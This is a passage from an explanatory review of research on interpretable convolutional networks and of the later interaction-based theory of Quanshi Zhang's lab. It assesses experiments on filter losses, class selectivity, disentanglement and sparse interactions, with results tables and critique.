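When the networks had to distinguish six or thirty kinds of animals, accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 8.0 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving filters clear meanings early in training makes the rest of the learning easier. The interpretable networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may have raised their accuracy. The later journal paper compares their location instability with that of ordinary networks given the same extra layer, but it does not compare the accuracy of the two.

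The extra layer explains some of the improvement in stability. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, adding an ordinary layer to VGG-16 reduced instability on the Pascal VOC animals from 0.139 to 0.125, about a third of the total improvement.

The interpretable networks were also easier to fool. Smaller alterations to a bird photograph changed their output, which the paper attributes to the networks ignoring textures.

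### Does the location metric favour the filter loss?

The loss and the metric overlap to some extent, since both treat a filter's strongest unit as the location of a part and both suit small, compact parts. But the loss rewards a single peak within each image, so a filter could satisfy it by picking the head in one photograph and the tail in the next, which the metric would penalize.

A more serious problem is that the filter loss may not be responsible for the result. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* also reports results for networks trained with the mask layer but without the filter loss. In the top layer of VGG-16, instability was 0.094 without the loss and 0.096 with it. The other three networks also showed almost no difference. The mask probably produces the result by itself, because it restricts classification to what lies near the peak.

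The loss did help in the layer below, where VGG-16's instability was 0.139 for the ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with the mask and the loss. The loss also made activations more concentrated, with 57% of a VGG-16 filter's activation falling within the area of the mask, compared with 37% without the loss. This measure is close to what the loss directly rewards, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked as designed.

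Bau's metric is a more independent check because it uses outlines drawn by people and predates the filter loss. But Zhang and colleagues measured the interpretable filters after the mask had removed everything far from the peak, which makes a good overlap with a compact part more likely.

### An object detector, capsules and InfoGAN

The interpretable R-CNN, by Tianfu Wu and colleagues, detects objects using an And-Or graph of possible part arrangements. An ordinary R-CNN proposes regions of a photograph that might contain an object, converts the features in each region to a fixed-size grid, and classifies the result. Wu and colleagues replaced the conversion step with the graph. For each detected object, the program outputs a box and the best-fitting arrangement, as a tree of parts. It learns the arrangements without part labels. Zhang and Zhu show examples of these trees but do not report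 accuracy or how well the parts match real ones.

Capsule networks, by Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, replace units that output a single number with capsules that output a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length shows how strongly the capsule has detected something, and its direction describes the thing's properties. Each capsule sends its output mainly to the higher capsules whose outputs agree with it. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, separate numbers in a capsule's vector controlled properties such as stroke thickness, skew and width.

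InfoGAN, by Xi Chen and colleagues, generates images instead of classifying them. It builds on the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images from random numbers and another is trained to tell them from real ones. InfoGAN sets aside some of the input numbers as a code and trains the generator to maximize the mutual information between the code and the image. Changing a number in the code should then change the image in a visible, consistent way. After training, the code controlled the type, rotation and width of handwritten digits, the lighting in photographs of house numbers, the glasses, hairstyle and emotion in celebrity faces, and the width and rotation of computer models of faces and chairs.

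The interpretable CNN and the detector make parts readable, while capsules and InfoGAN mostly do this for properties such as thickness or lighting. The capsule evidence that Zhang and Zhu cite comes only from digits, a much easier case than photographs of animals.

### Teaching a network through its inner patterns

Middle-to-end learning uses readable patterns. Both of the survey's examples start from a CNN already trained to classify objects and build an And-Or graph on top of it to locate a part, such as a head.

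The graph in the question-answering method has four layers. The top layer represents the part, and the second contains alternative templates for it, perhaps a head seen from the front and one seen from the side. The third layer contains the smaller patterns that make up each template. The fourth contains units in a feature map, and each pattern can match any of a range of them, which allows for small shifts in position.

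The program uses its current graph to look for the part in all the unlabelled photographs. It finds those the graph explains badly, estimates how much it would gain from asking about each, and asks a person the most useful questions. The person says which template applies, or that the photograph needs a new one, and draws a box around the part. The program then improves the existing template or adds a branch to the graph.

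According to Zhang and Zhu, this method located parts at least as well as Fast R-CNN methods, using one sixth to one third of the part annotations. The saving applies only to part annotations, because the underlying CNN had already learned from a large set of object labels. Some of the saving may also come from choosing informative photographs to ask about, which can help a model learn whether or not it is interpretable.

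Human pruning depends more directly on readability. A person marks a part in about three photographs, and the program displays the CNN patterns that seem related to that part. The person then deletes the patterns that belong to something else. Zhang and Zhu report better part localization after this step but give no numbers.

Neither example uses an interpretable CNN. The survey shows that people can teach with patterns extracted from an ordinary CNN, but not that training a CNN to be interpretable makes it easier to teach.

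### Whether networks need filters with one meaning

The filter loss pushes each filter to respond to one category, a property that researchers call class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether it helps. They measured a filter's selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is its average response to its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its average response to the others. Their full formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator, which prevents division by zero. A filter that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then added the average score to the training loss, with a weight that could either encourage selectivity or discourage it.

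Discouraging selectivity improved accuracy or did it little harm. In ResNet18, a CNN trained on small photographs from Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. The most selectivity that Leavitt and Morcos could recover from any combination of filters also fell, so it had not simply moved into such combinations. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and to about 25% at a strong setting.

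This seems to contradict the interpretable CNN's accuracy gains on six and thirty animal classes. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. VGG-16's interpretable layers have 512 filters each, which is plenty for six classes but fewer than one per class for a thousand. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* concedes that with many categories, each gets only a few filters, and accuracy would suffer unless the layer were much larger.

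The effect of selectivity also depends on the layer and the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied ResNet-50, a larger network, on the full ImageNet collection. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply at the start of training and then fell. Suppressing it from the beginning significantly reduced accuracy, but suppressing it from the fifth pass through the data onwards made little difference. In the last group of layers, switching off selective filters did more damage at every stage of training than switching off random ones. Since the interpretable CNN modifies only the top layers, this result supports its design more than the 2020 one does, though it doesn't show that adding selectivity there would help.

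The evidence on robustness is mixed too. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which enforcing selectivity sometimes made networks harder to fool with deliberately altered images. The interpretable CNNs were easier to fool. Selecting for a class evidently affects robustness differently from selecting for one compact part of it.

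### Can a network find meaningful factors without labels?

InfoGAN was meant to learn meaningful factors from unlabelled images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Suppose that width and rotation vary independently and follow bell curves of equal spread. Two mixtures of them, one proportional to their sum and the other to their difference, are also independent, follow the same kind of curve, and can generate exactly the same images. The images alone therefore don't determine which pair is width and rotation.

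Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and a lucky random starting point could matter more than good settings. Models with better scores did not reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer examples. The experiments covered variational autoencoders, a different family of models from InfoGAN, so only the theorem applies directly to InfoGAN. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that disentanglement metrics do not always measure the same thing.

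The theorem does not apply to the interpretable CNN, which has class labels and a strong built-in assumption that a part is a single compact peak. The finding about learning from fewer examples is a bigger problem for Zhang and Zhu's hopes. But Locatello and colleagues caution that their models did not disentangle reliably, and in middle-to-end learning a person supplies the guidance those models lacked.

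### Successors: labelled concepts and groups of filters

The method in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) requires labeled examples of concepts. It replaces one of a network's normalization layers with a layer that removes the correlations between filters, then rotates the result so that each chosen concept, such as "bed" or "airplane", lines up with its own axis. The examples of each concept can come from a separate dataset, so the main one doesn't need concept labels.

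After one more pass through the data, four networks stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy on Places365, a large collection of scenes. VGG-16 went from 53.6% to 53.3%, and ResNet50 from 54.7% to 54.9%. Whitening also separated the concepts, lowering the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts from about 0.74 in a standard network to about 0.05. Chen and colleagues say that the method gives insight into what a network is doing but does not fully explain its computations. The accuracy tests aligned only three concepts at a time, so most of the layer had no concept assigned to it.

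Zhang's own laboratory kept the goal of learning without part labels but gave up the idea that each filter should work alone. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, with Zhang as corresponding author, observe that a CNN usually represents a part with several filters together. They divide the filters into groups and train each group to respond to the same thing:

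$$\mathrm{Loss} = -\sum_{k} \frac{\text{similarity among filters within group } k}{\text{similarity of group } k \text{ to all filters}}$$

The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps, plus 1. The program alternates between training the network and regrouping the filters. Because the loss has no template, a group can learn an irregular shape or a region with no fixed shape, such as the sky behind a bird.

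The new design recovered much of the lost accuracy on single animals but not on the harder task. These are the results on Pascal VOC:

| Network and task | Ordinary | Interpretable CNN | Compositional CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, one animal | 98.66% | 95.39% | 97.12% |
| ResNet-18, one animal | 97.77% | 93.30% | 96.90% |
| DenseNet-121, one animal | 98.29% | 96.55% | 97.52% |
| VGG-16, six animals | 89.71% | 91.60% | 87.51% |

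The paper also partly answers whether the old metrics suited the old loss. Shen and colleagues write that the interpretable CNN could represent only parts in "ball-like areas", and that the earlier metrics could assess only such parts and relied on strong assumptions about an object's structure. Their two replacement metrics measure how consistently a filter's active area falls on the same labelled region and how much of the image the filters cover together. Considering both prevents a network from scoring well by having every filter detect the same small patch. At equal coverage, the compositional filters were more consistent than those of the interpretable CNN, while ordinary filters did little better than feature maps shuffled at random between images.

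## Citations of the survey and the lab's later research

### Who cites the survey

Crossref, an index built from the reference lists that publishers supply, had counted 730 citations of the survey by late May 2026, or just under 90 a year since it came out.

Three broad reviews from 2020 cite the survey: *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* and *Explainable Deep Learning*, a guide for newcomers. All three also cite original papers by Zhang and Zhu's group. The newcomers' guide, for example, cites the papers on the explanatory graph and the decision tree. Since a review can credit a method by citing its original paper, these three probably cite the survey as a general reference on interpretability.

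The reasons for its popularity can also only be inferred. It came out early, while the field was growing quickly. It is free and short, and its title makes it convenient to cite in an opening sentence about black boxes. The five directions probably helped less. If other researchers had adopted them, the phrase "middle-to-end learning" might have come into wider use, but it doesn't appear in any later title on Zhang's own publication list, which runs to December 2025 on the computer science bibliography dblp.

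### From object parts to mathematics

Zhang's new laboratory in Shanghai at first continued the survey's research programme. An undated university profile, whose newest listed papers are from 2018, gives Zhang's aims as building interpretable models, turning trained networks into readable hierarchies, and learning from little data.

Two projects from 2018 extended the survey directly, and both appeared again as short papers in 2019. One trained an "explainer" network, without part labels, to break an already trained CNN's feature maps into object-part features and rebuild the maps from them. The other, network transplanting, took up the survey's idea of merging CNNs. It moves the module for one category or task out of a trained network and into a shared one, so the shared network can grow one module at a time.

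By the end of 2020, the lab's emphasis had changed. *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science* (Zhang, 2020), a tutorial for the IJCAI conference, divided the field into semantic and mathematical explanation. Semantic explanation covers most of the survey's subject matter, such as which concepts a network uses. Mathematical explanation concerns how much a network can represent and why standard training techniques work. Zhang compared the first to asking how a car accident happened, and the second to asking how often to expect an accident from a car that has run safely for a year.

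Zhang called many semantic explanations "heuristic technologies, rather than science". Different methods gave conflicting results for the same image, had little theory behind them, and rarely helped anyone improve a network. The tutorial still included explanatory graphs and interpretable filters, but it classed them as "fine-grained" and used "strict" only for methods from game theory. One slide also included a warning that a mathematical proof is not the same as understanding, and I think that warning is fair for the work that followed.

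### What an interaction is

The later theory treats a network as a game in which the inputs are players. An input might be a word or a patch of an image. The researcher masks some inputs, replacing them with a neutral filler, and records the network's output $v(T)$ when only the inputs in the set $T$ remain. The interaction of a set $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$, also called the order of the interaction. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in 1963 to study bargaining.

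Suppose a network scores how strongly a sentence suggests heavy rain. With both "cats" and "dogs" masked, the score is 0. With only "cats" visible it is 1, with only "dogs" it is 2, and with both it is 5. The interaction of the pair is

$$I(\text{cats, dogs}) = 5 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 2$$

The two words together add 2 points that neither adds alone. The single words have interactions of 1 and 2, and the three interactions add up to the full score of 5. Masking "cats" removes its own 1 point and the pair's 2 points.

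The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among players, splits each interaction equally among its members. If "cats" contributes 1 alone, "dogs" contributes 2 alone, and their interaction contributes another 2, then "cats" gets 2 and "dogs" gets 3. The lab argues that fourteen attribution methods can all be described as different ways of sharing out interactions.

The interactions always add up to the network's output, however the researcher masks the input, and this would be true of any function. Ten inputs, for example, have 1,024 masked versions and 1,024 possible sets, counting the empty one, so there are always enough interactions to reproduce every output exactly. The lab calls this universal matching and treats it as evidence that the explanation is faithful, but it would hold even for a network that gave random outputs. The theory is informative about real networks only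 if a few interactions are enough to reproduce the outputs.

Later papers add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one member of the set is present. If "disappointing" and "uninspiring" each lower a film review's score by 1, and both together also lower it by only 1, the formula above gives three effects of −1, −1 and +1. A single OR interaction of −1 describes the same behaviour. To decide how much of the output belongs to each type, the program searches for the split that minimises the total size of all the interactions. This shortens the explanations, so some of their brevity comes from the search.

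### Are a few interactions enough?

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that a network has relatively few strong interactions if it meets three conditions:

- Interactions above some order $M$ are zero.
- The average output rises, or at least doesn't fall, as more inputs become visible.
- The average output doesn't collapse when many inputs are masked. With $m'$ inputs visible, it must be at least $(m'/m)^p$ times the average with $m$ visible, for some constant $p$.

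If $p$ is 1, showing half the words must on average produce at least half the rise in score. In the experiments, $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5. Under these conditions, the limit on the number of strong interactions grows roughly as a power of the number of inputs, instead of doubling with each added input. The limit is much weaker when positive and negative interactions nearly cancel.

Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. They chose ten words from each sentence, which gave 1,024 possible subsets per sentence, and counted an interaction as strong if it exceeded 5% of the largest one.

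| Model | Strong interactions, average | Limit from the theorem, average | Sentences meeting the second condition | Strong interactions where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 | 89.9% | 42.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 | 84.5% | 79.7 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 | 87.5% | 65.9 |

Only 3% to 5% of the possible interactions were strong. This is good evidence of sparsity for ten words, although the number of strong interactions varied a lot between sentences. Interactions were also fairly sparse where the second condition failed, so the theorem can't fully explain the sparsity. The first condition was easy to meet here, because the researchers set $M$ to 9, which excludes only the interaction of all ten words.

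Some tasks break the conditions. To tell whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s, a network needs every digit, and changing any one of them reverses the answer, so interactions may not be sparse at all. Ren and colleagues argue that such tasks are unlike ordinary classification. Their argument is reasonable for recognising dogs but less obviously so for arithmetic or computer code.

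The lab has also been inconsistent about how strong the result is. One of its 2024 papers gives the exponent in the limit as 0.9 to 1.2 and another gives it as 1.9 to 2.2, which is a tenfold difference with ten inputs.

### Two phases of learning

The lab also uses interactions to describe training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, tracked seven deep neural networks on six datasets of images, text and 3D shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength was in medium-sized sets of inputs. Random outputs would produce roughly the same pattern, because ten inputs form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one.

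In the first phase of training, the medium and large interactions faded and small ones grew. In the second, the networks gradually learned larger and larger ones. Shortly after the second phase began, the gap between training error and test error started to widen, a usual sign of overfitting, but accuracy on the test data was still rising. So in the second phase a network begins to learn some patterns that don't carry over to new data, but it would be a mistake to stop training there.

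*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offered a proof that treats training as fitting a weighted sum of interactions while random noise in the network gradually decreases. An interaction of $k$ inputs combines $2^k$ outputs, so the variance of its noise is $2^k$ times that of one output. The variance for a set of ten inputs is therefore 512 times that for a single input. While the network is still noisy, the best fit relies on small sets, and larger ones become useful as the noise falls.

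This mechanism is plausible, and the theory's curves match the measured ones well. The match is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the researchers took the final interactions from the trained network and chose the noise level at each stage of training to give the best fit. The theory therefore describes how interactions change between a random start and a known end, but doesn't predict when overfitting will begin. The noise formula also applies mainly to the second phase. Ren and colleagues explain the first phase more loosely, as the network removing its random initial interactions.

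The idea has had at least one practical use. Images altered to fool one network often fool others too. In the 2020 tutorial, Zhang reported that existing methods for altering the images did this more often when they also penalized interactions between the altered pixels. The rate rose from 54.6–98.8% to 70.2–99.1%. Those experiments used an older measure of interaction, defined for pairs of inputs, which can be built up from the interactions described here.

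### First principles and language models

In 2025 the lab published another article in the same journal as the survey. *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether interactions could be the basic theory from which other explanations of neural networks follow. It cites the theory's account of learning, vulnerability to altered images and attribution methods. The journal labelled the article a "Personal View", and the abstract calls the question an open problem. That description is suitably modest, since a theory can describe many results in the same terms without explaining why they occur.

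Another paper from 2025, *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, returns to the network's middle layers. It defines interactions between the main components of those layers' features instead of between inputs, and tracks them through training.

The lab's recent work also covers language models. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked whether different models use the same interactions. They gave the same prompt to pairs of models from a set of 15 and examined how each model arrived at the same next word or piece of a word. They counted an interaction as shared if both models had it and it pushed the score in the same direction. The paper's 45 references do not include the 2018 survey.

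The models shared only 2 to 22 interactions per prediction, compared with 58 to 78 that they did not share. But the shared interactions were stronger and usually involved fewer words. In more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, the shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score. Older models, such as BERT-large, had less in common with the others. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on the same patterns.

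The percentages can mislead because positive and negative effects cancel before the comparison. For example, if the shared interactions add 0.8 to a score while the others add 3 and subtract 2.8, the others contribute a net 0.2. The shared ones then get 80% of the credit, even though the unshared effects are much larger in total. Lou and colleagues argue that effects that cancel behave like noise. That may be right, but masking one word could stop them from cancelling and so change the score. The researchers also chose target words that both models ranked highly, so the models already agreed to some extent on the answer.

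### Objections and the lab's replies

The most basic problem is what to put in place of a missing input. The lab usually uses an average value, and for language models it replaces the word's numerical code with a fixed filler. Suppose a different filler raised the score for "cats" alone from 1 to 2 in the earlier example. The interaction of "cats" and "dogs" would then fall from 2 to 1, although the network hadn't changed. In the 2020 tutorial, Zhang listed the choice of filler for Shapley values as an unresolved issue. In a 2023 ICLR paper, the lab learned the filler by favoring values that made the interactions sparse. This gives a consistent rule, but sparsity is then no longer independent evidence about the network.

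The amount of computation is a more practical limit, because each extra input doubles the number of masked versions. Ten inputs need 1,024 runs of the network, twenty need about a million, and thirty about a billion, so the experiments usually involve around ten words or image patches. Lou and colleagues picked ten meaningful words at random from each prompt, and say they left out larger models because of the computation required. These tests don't show whether a few interactions would still be enough for a prompt of a thousand words.

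One response from the lab, *HarsanyiNet* (2023), is a network designed to produce exact Shapley values in a single run. This avoids the extra computation for networks built that way, but it doesn't explain a network that somebody else has already trained. Lou and colleagues also cite *SPEX* (2025), a method by Justin Singh Kang and colleagues for scaling interaction explanations to language models. Work on the problem by an outside group is a better sign for the approach than another paper from the Shanghai lab would be.

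Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, conceded that no theory guaranteed that interactions are concepts a person would recognise, so they looked for indirect signs. They found about 20 to 80 strong interactions per input, and the lab reports that the same interactions tend to recur across examples of a category and to push the score in a consistent direction. These properties are useful, but a meaningless pattern could also have them.

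Only some of the lab's own examples make sense to a reader. "Strong" and "spatial" together make a language model more likely to continue with "variation", but it is harder to see why "fly" or "airspace" should make "rules" less likely. In the sparsity paper, Ren and colleagues explicitly set aside "cognitive issues". The preprint's title refers to "symbolic concepts", while the conference version's title uses "interaction primitives", which is a better name for what they measured.

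Most of the evidence for the theory comes from the lab itself. The critics it answers, such as Cynthia Rudin and Marzyeh Ghassemi, objected to after-the-fact explanations of neural networks in general, and the lab cites no outside critique of interactions in particular. One general objection still applies, which is that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same reasoning. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that interactions can be trusted because they are sparse, match the network's outputs and recur across examples. These are all properties of the network's outputs, so they don't show that anything inside the network computes "cats AND dogs", and Ren and colleagues concede that no explicit neuron does.

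### What lasted, and what became of the forecasts

The lab still wants to replace a network's millions of numbers with a short list of symbols, and it still uses the words AND and OR, but the symbols now mean something else. A node in an explanatory graph stands for a visible part, such as an ear, in a known place relative to other parts. An interaction is a set of inputs with a number attached, and it usually has no link to any filter or layer. The newer method loses the spatial detail but also works on text.

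The lab's research changed gradually. Journal versions of the interpretable CNN, the explanatory graph and the question-answering method all came out in 2021, as did the compositional CNN. By 2025, five of the eleven entries on Zhang's publication list had "interaction" or "interactions" in the title.

The lab moved away from middle-to-end learning, although Zhang and Zhu had predicted that it would remain a "fundamental research direction". The question-answering paper of 2021 appears to be the last on the list in which people teach a network through its parts. The title of a 2023 preprint describes the reverse aim, to explain how a network plays the board game Go and "let people learn". The lab did keep the idea of intervening inside a network during training. In experiments from 2020, it penalised interactions directly to reduce overfitting, without anyone having to read or correct them.

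The lab took the merging of CNNs a little further after the survey. Network transplanting appeared as a full conference paper in 2023, five years after the first preprint, but no later title on the list mentions it.

Zhang and Zhu also expected that people would debug networks by using the meanings of the networks' inner patterns. In the 2020 tutorial, Zhang instead classed debugging with the field's mathematical work. Other researchers have come closer to the original idea with methods such as SALVE, which uses sparse autoencoders.
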